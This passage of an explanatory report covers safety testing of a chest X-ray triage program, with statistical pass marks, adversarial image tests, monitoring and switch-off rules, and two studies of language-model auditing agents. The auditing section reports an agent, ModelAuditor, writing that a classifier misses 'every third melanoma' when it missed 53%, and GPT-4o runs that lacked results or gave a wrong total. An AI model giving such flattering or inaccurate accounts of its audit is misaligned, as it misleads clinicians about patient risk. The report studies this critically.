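If the program misses a patient's collapsed lung, the patient waits about 38 minutes longer than if the program had found it, but less than 3 minutes longer than without the software. The second delay rises to 15 minutes if the program also flags many healthy patients. Thompson and colleagues found that triage software is most effective in busy, short-staffed departments. Missed patients are also delayed most there, because the queue is longest.

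The model leaves out a danger unrelated to the queue. An emergency doctor who sees "Analysed, no priority" may stop suspecting a collapsed lung and send the patient home.

A withheld X-ray that keeps its place in the queue waits as long as an unflagged one, 39 minutes on average, so the notice helps only if someone acts on it, for instance by phoning the radiologist about a breathless patient. If the software moved withheld X-rays to an error folder that somebody opened every eight hours, the average wait would be about four hours, and withholding an output would be more dangerous than silently missing the disease.

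### Who makes the test set and who hides it

LungFirst's test set has six categories. In each, clinicians decide beforehand what a safe response is.

| Category | Who makes it | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part | Radiographers at outside hospitals find X-rays of abdomens and limbs filed as chests | Not analysed |
| Children | Several hospitals supply chest X-rays of patients under 18 | Not analysed |
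| Damaged file | Test engineers cut files short, blank out areas or scramble the brightness values | Not analysed |
| New scanner | Hospitals supply X-rays of adults with a collapsed lung from a scanner that is not on the list | Priority or not analysed |
| Rare disease | Specialist centres supply X-rays of adults with a collapsed lung and a lung disease missing from the training data | Priority or not analysed |
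| Altered image | An outside security team changes X-rays that show a collapsed lung | Priority or not analysed |

For the first three categories, the tester counts any other label as a silent failure, even if the patient's lungs are healthy. The label "Analysed, no priority" on a knee X-ray falsely indicates to staff that the software has examined a chest.

An outside custodian, such as a university statistics unit, keeps the images and correct answers. The developers know the six category names, which come from the hazard list, but not which scanner, rare diseases, file faults or attacks the custodian has chosen. The security team also tests the defence on attack families that were not used to develop it, as described earlier for X-ray classifiers. It runs each X-ray through the device before and after alteration to distinguish misses caused by the attack from ordinary ones.

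Before the custodian runs anything, the manufacturer fixes and dates:

- the software version, threshold, input checks and wording of the labels
- the safe response and number of cases in each category
- the pass marks and the formula for each result
- the method for deciding whether a lung has collapsed, such as a CT scan on the same day

ISO's draft recommends setting acceptance criteria at the start of development, because a team that has seen the test results may choose criteria to fit them. It also keeps these criteria separate from the limits on acceptable risk. LungFirst could pass every test and still be too dangerous to sell, for example if many doctors misread its labels.

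### What 299 X-rays without a failure prove

If LungFirst's true rate of silent failure in a category is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The upper bound is 1.0% with no failures in 299 cases and 4.9% with none in 60. One failure in 299 raises the bound to 1.6%, and a manufacturer that wants to allow one failure and still show a rate below 1% needs 473 cases. The manufacturer has to choose that number before testing, because the bound no longer holds if it adds cases after a failure until the result looks good.

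The 299 cases in a category must be independent, so each image has to come from a different patient; altering one patient's X-ray in 299 ways is not enough. Images from different patients may still share a feature that affects the result. Suppose all the children's X-rays come from a hospital that records every birth date. The age check stops all 299, and the tester reports an upper bound of 1%. The same check might stop none at another hospital that removes birth dates from its files. The custodian should therefore collect images from several hospitals and report each hospital's results separately.

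A device with a true failure rate below 1% can still easily fail this test. At a rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Manufacturers may object that a small test with a strict pass mark often rejects good devices, and they are right. Testing more cases and allowing a few failures would be fairer to them and protect patients just as well.

### The next kind of unusual X-ray

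The 1% bound applies only to the kind of X-ray tested. Testing 299 children's X-rays, or even 299,000, does not show how LungFirst responds to a patient with an artificial heart. To estimate the risk from untested kinds of X-ray, the tester has to count the kinds tested instead of the images.

Suppose the tester has measured the failure rate on *k* kinds of unusual X-ray, and the hospital then meets a new kind. If the kinds are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have turned up is equally likely, any of the *k* + 1 kinds is equally likely to be the worst. Ignoring ties, this gives

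$$P(\text{the next kind is worse than all }k\text{ tested})=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

LungFirst's test set has five kinds of input that occur without an attacker, which leaves a chance of 1/6, or 17%. Testing 19 kinds would reduce it to 5%. Testing five kinds with 299 cases each takes 1,495 X-rays, while testing 19 kinds with 60 cases each takes 1,140. The wider test is more likely to reveal a kind of input that makes the device fail, but it measures each failure rate less precisely.

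Even 17% is probably optimistic, because the manufacturer tested the kinds it could think of, and its developers built checks for several of them. The next kind is likely to be one nobody thought of, and the formula does not limit how much worse that kind could be. A manufacturer could also reach 19 kinds on paper by counting 15 similar scanners separately, but a hospital would learn very little from that about how the device would handle a new disease.

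An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption altogether, because the attacker chooses the next kind and does not meet it by chance. Suppose an attacker invents *m* new kinds of alteration, tries them all on a copy of the software, and keeps the most effective. Even if the new kinds were exchangeable with the tested ones, the chance that at least one is worse than all those tested would be

$$P(\text{at least one new kind is worse})=\frac{m}{k+m}$$

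With 5 tested kinds and 20 attempts, that chance is 80%. With 19 tested kinds, it is still 51%. A capable attacker does better, because they learn from each attempt. The same objection applies within one kind of attack, since the attacker can pick the X-rays on which the attack works.

### Pass marks for silent failures and needless withholding

The table gives illustrative pass marks. The last column shows the 95% upper bound if LungFirst only just passes.

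| Category | Cases | Silent failures allowed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part | 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Children | 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Damaged file | 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| New scanner | 299 | 20 | 9.6% |
| Rare disease | 60 | 4 | 14.6% |
| Image altered after it leaves the scanner | 299 | 0 | Not valid against an attacker |

A pass mark of zero makes sense where an input check should stop every image. It would be unrealistic for the new scanner, since LungFirst misses 10% of collapsed lungs even on familiar equipment. Staying within the limit of 20 gives reasonable confidence that the silent failure rate on the new scanner is no higher than 10%. The limit for rare diseases is looser because so few patients have both a rare lung disease and a collapsed lung.

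To detect altered images, LungFirst relies on a hash that the scanner stores with each X-ray. The security team changes 299 files between the scanner and the software, and LungFirst should mark all of them "Not analysed". The team also tries to replace the stored hash, and attacks the model directly with the hash check switched off. These two tests have no pass mark, but their results limit what the manufacturer can claim.

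A separate pass mark prevents the manufacturer from meeting the other pass marks by having LungFirst withhold nearly every answer. Among 2,000 ordinary adult X-rays, LungFirst may withhold at most 45 answers, whether or not they were right. With 45 withheld, the upper bound on the withholding rate is 2.9%, which would mean up to about six notices a day in a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays daily.

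Each of these bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and with six valid bounds the chance that at least one is too low could reach about 26%. A manufacturer that wants 95% confidence in all six together needs 477 clean cases instead of 299 in each category with a pass mark of zero. ISO 14971 requires top management to define the policy for setting limits on risk, so the company's leaders should decide whether the extra assurance justifies the extra testing.

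### Testing what staff do after a warning

According to the FDA's product database, this type of software establishes effective triage through high sensitivity and specificity, with an AUROC above 95%. A high AUROC on stored images does not show that a withheld X-ray stays in the queue or that anyone reads the notice. The Federal Register gives a more practical example of effectiveness, a shorter time until named groups of clinicians review the urgent images.

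LungFirst's workflow test uses a copy of the reading queue filled with past patients' X-rays, so no current patient waits longer because of it. Radiographers and radiologists at two hospitals work through it in four-hour sessions, some at night. The custodian inserts 60 X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung who are recorded as breathless in the written notes. LungFirst withholds its output on all 60. Staff see the notice in only half the sessions, which contain 30 of these X-rays.

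The tester records:

- whether each X-ray keeps its place, and how long it waits
- whether someone contacts the radiologist within ten minutes
- whether the radiologist then recognises the collapsed lung
- how staff explain each label when asked afterwards

The pass mark might be that all 60 X-rays stay in the queue and that staff call about at least 27 of the 30 with a notice. The 30 sessions without a notice are a necessary control, because if staff call about 26 of those patients anyway, the breathlessness prompts the calls and the notice adds almost nothing.

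Some sessions should contain many notices and others few, to show whether staff respond less when notices are frequent. The custodian should also insert X-rays of collapsed lungs that LungFirst has labelled "Analysed, no priority". If radiologists miss the collapse more often on these than on the same X-rays without a label, the label causes harm. Staff know they are taking part in a test and will probably be more careful than usual, so the hospital should repeat the measurements in the first months of real use.

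### Monitoring, retesting and switching off

Radiologists eventually read every X-ray in LungFirst's queue, so a hospital can compare the program's labels with the final reports. An eye-screening clinic that never sends its negative patients to a specialist cannot make this comparison. The hospital's comparison still undercounts failures, because radiologists miss some collapsed lungs too.

At 200 X-rays a day, about 120 patients a month have a collapsed lung, and LungFirst should miss about 12. The hospital could investigate if it counts 19 or more misses in a month. If the miss rate hasn't changed, chance alone would cause that in about 3% of months. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, the count would reach 19 in about 90% of months. Smaller increases would take longer to notice.

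BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* lists model drift and retraining among the risks that the ISO supplement covers. LungFirst's plan links changes like these to specific actions:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A new scanner, or new software on an old one | Withhold outputs for its images until they pass the new-scanner test |
| A new version of LungFirst or a new threshold | Repeat every test on fresh hidden images |
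| 19 or more missed cases in a month | Review them by scanner, ward and patient group, then retest the affected category |
| More than 5% of X-rays withheld in a week | Look for a change in the incoming files |
| A newly published kind of attack | Have the security team try it |
| Another triage program in the same queue | Recalculate the waits |
| A withheld X-ray missing from the queue | Switch LungFirst off immediately |

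Each triage program moves the patients it flags ahead of others, so adding another program can affect wait times. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulated queues with several such programs. Under some conditions, waits fell for patients with a disease that one of the programs looks for. The paper recommends simulating a department's workflow before installing several programs together.

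If retests reused the same images, developers could gradually tune the software to them, so the custodian should keep part of the collection in reserve and give developers only the counts.

Under the rollback rule, the radiologist on duty can switch LungFirst off without asking the manufacturer, and the queue then returns to order of arrival. Going back to an earlier version makes sense only when an update caused the fault. If a new scanner caused it, the earlier version may fail too. LungFirst restarts once it has passed the test for whatever went wrong.

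Switching the device off would also make about 108 patients a month, whose collapsed lungs it would have flagged, wait roughly 36 minutes instead of 15 seconds. The hospital should therefore investigate an unusual number of missed cases before switching it off, but an X-ray disappearing from the queue justifies an immediate stop. The hospital should practise the procedure, including at night, and record how long it takes.

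### Automated auditing agents

Running all these tests takes time and specialist skill. Two studies examined whether software agents built on language models could do some of the work.

Kuhn and Buettner (2025) present ModelAuditor in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*. The user tells it where a diagnostic model will be used, then two copies of a language model debate which measures to use and which image changes to test. ModelAuditor selects from a catalogue of 22 changes, such as compression or small rotations, runs the tests and writes a report. An audit took 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and cost about 50 cents.

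ModelAuditor found that modest changes in brightness lowered a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, which means the classifier missed 53% of melanomas. But ModelAuditor wrote in its report that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. A clinician who read only the report would seriously underestimate how many melanomas the classifier misses.

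Kuhn and Buettner also used the agent's advice to retrain models for tumour tissue, chest X-rays and skin lesions. They report in their abstract that this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost on images from new settings, but in their results section they describe the recovery as "most" of the loss. The advice worked better than a standard set of random image changes, which made the skin models worse on images from an Australian clinic.

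*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a security audit from written instructions. Each agent had to program four measurements and combine them into a score from 0 to 100. The measurements were resistance to small changes in the input, distance from the point where the answer changes, accuracy of the stated probabilities, and whether an outsider could tell whose records were in the training data. Three language models each audited six clinical models three times, for 54 runs.

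| Agent | Runs completed correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | None |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | Five runs without a result file, one empty file, one wrong total |

The total was 34.84 instead of 56.84, although all four measurements behind it were acceptable. A short program that recalculates the total would catch that error.

The agents received step-by-step outlines of every attack, so Eniolade tested only whether they could follow a method, not find a new weakness. The audited models were also much simpler than the neural networks that read X-rays. The scoring scheme has not had independent peer review. Its averaging can also hide a serious fault. One breast-cancer model had almost no resistance to small changes (0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1) but still scored 57 out of 100 because it did well on the other measurements. Two other models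 had perfect resistance, but Eniolade acknowledges that the attack may have been too weak to affect them.

For LungFirst, an agent could easily rerun tests of brightness, contrast and compression after every update, and write a first version of the attack code. A person should recalculate the agent's figures and compare them with the written summary. These image changes cannot turn an adult's X-ray into a child's, so hospitals still have to supply most of the test set. By default, ModelAuditor uses only 10% of the images, which would leave 6 of the 60 patients with rare diseases. The agent should have no access to the custodian's images, because any changes it suggests no longer count as unseen if developers retrain LungFirst on them.

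### One claim the data support and one they do not

The evidence file should let an assessor trace each statement about safety back to a result. One way to arrange it is as *claim, argument and evidence*. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim and under what conditions. The evidence is a set of dated documents that someone outside the company can check.

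Suppose LungFirst passed with these results. It failed silently on 14 of 299 X-rays from the new scanner and 3 of 60 showing rare diseases, but never on wrong body parts, children or damaged files. The hash check stopped all 299 files changed after they left the scanner. With the check switched off, an adaptive attack hid the collapsed lung in 171 of 299 X-rays.

| Part | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
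| Claim | At hospitals that record birth dates in the image file, LungFirst withholds its output on at least 99% of children's chest X-rays. |
| Argument | It withheld its output on all 299 X-rays, each from a different child, at six hospitals. If it failed on 1% or more, a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance. |
| Evidence | The dated test protocol, the custodian's log, the software version, the result for each hospital, and the code and tests for the age check |

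This claim specifies the patients, the condition the check depends on and the rate. The argument relies on the six hospitals resembling the ones that will buy LungFirst, which the assessor can question by looking at the list.

The data do not support the claim "LungFirst fails safely on unfamiliar X-rays and unseen attacks." The test covered only five kinds of unusual X-ray. Even under a generous assumption, there would be a 17% chance that the next kind is worse than all five. LungFirst also failed silently on some X-rays from the new scanner, and the adaptive attack usually succeeded once the hash check was off. The hash check would not catch an image altered before the scanner stored its hash. Failing safely also depends on staff acting in time, and the workflow test covered only two hospitals.

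The manufacturer can replace that claim with narrower ones, such as an upper bound of 12% on silent failures for the rare diseases it tested. It should file the failed attempts and untested conditions with the successes, since the US rule for triage software requires the label to discuss situations where the device may fail. In a US submission, much of this material belongs in the risk management file. A hospital that removes birth dates from its images would learn from the file that the claim about children does not apply to those images, and could ask for a different check before buying the software.
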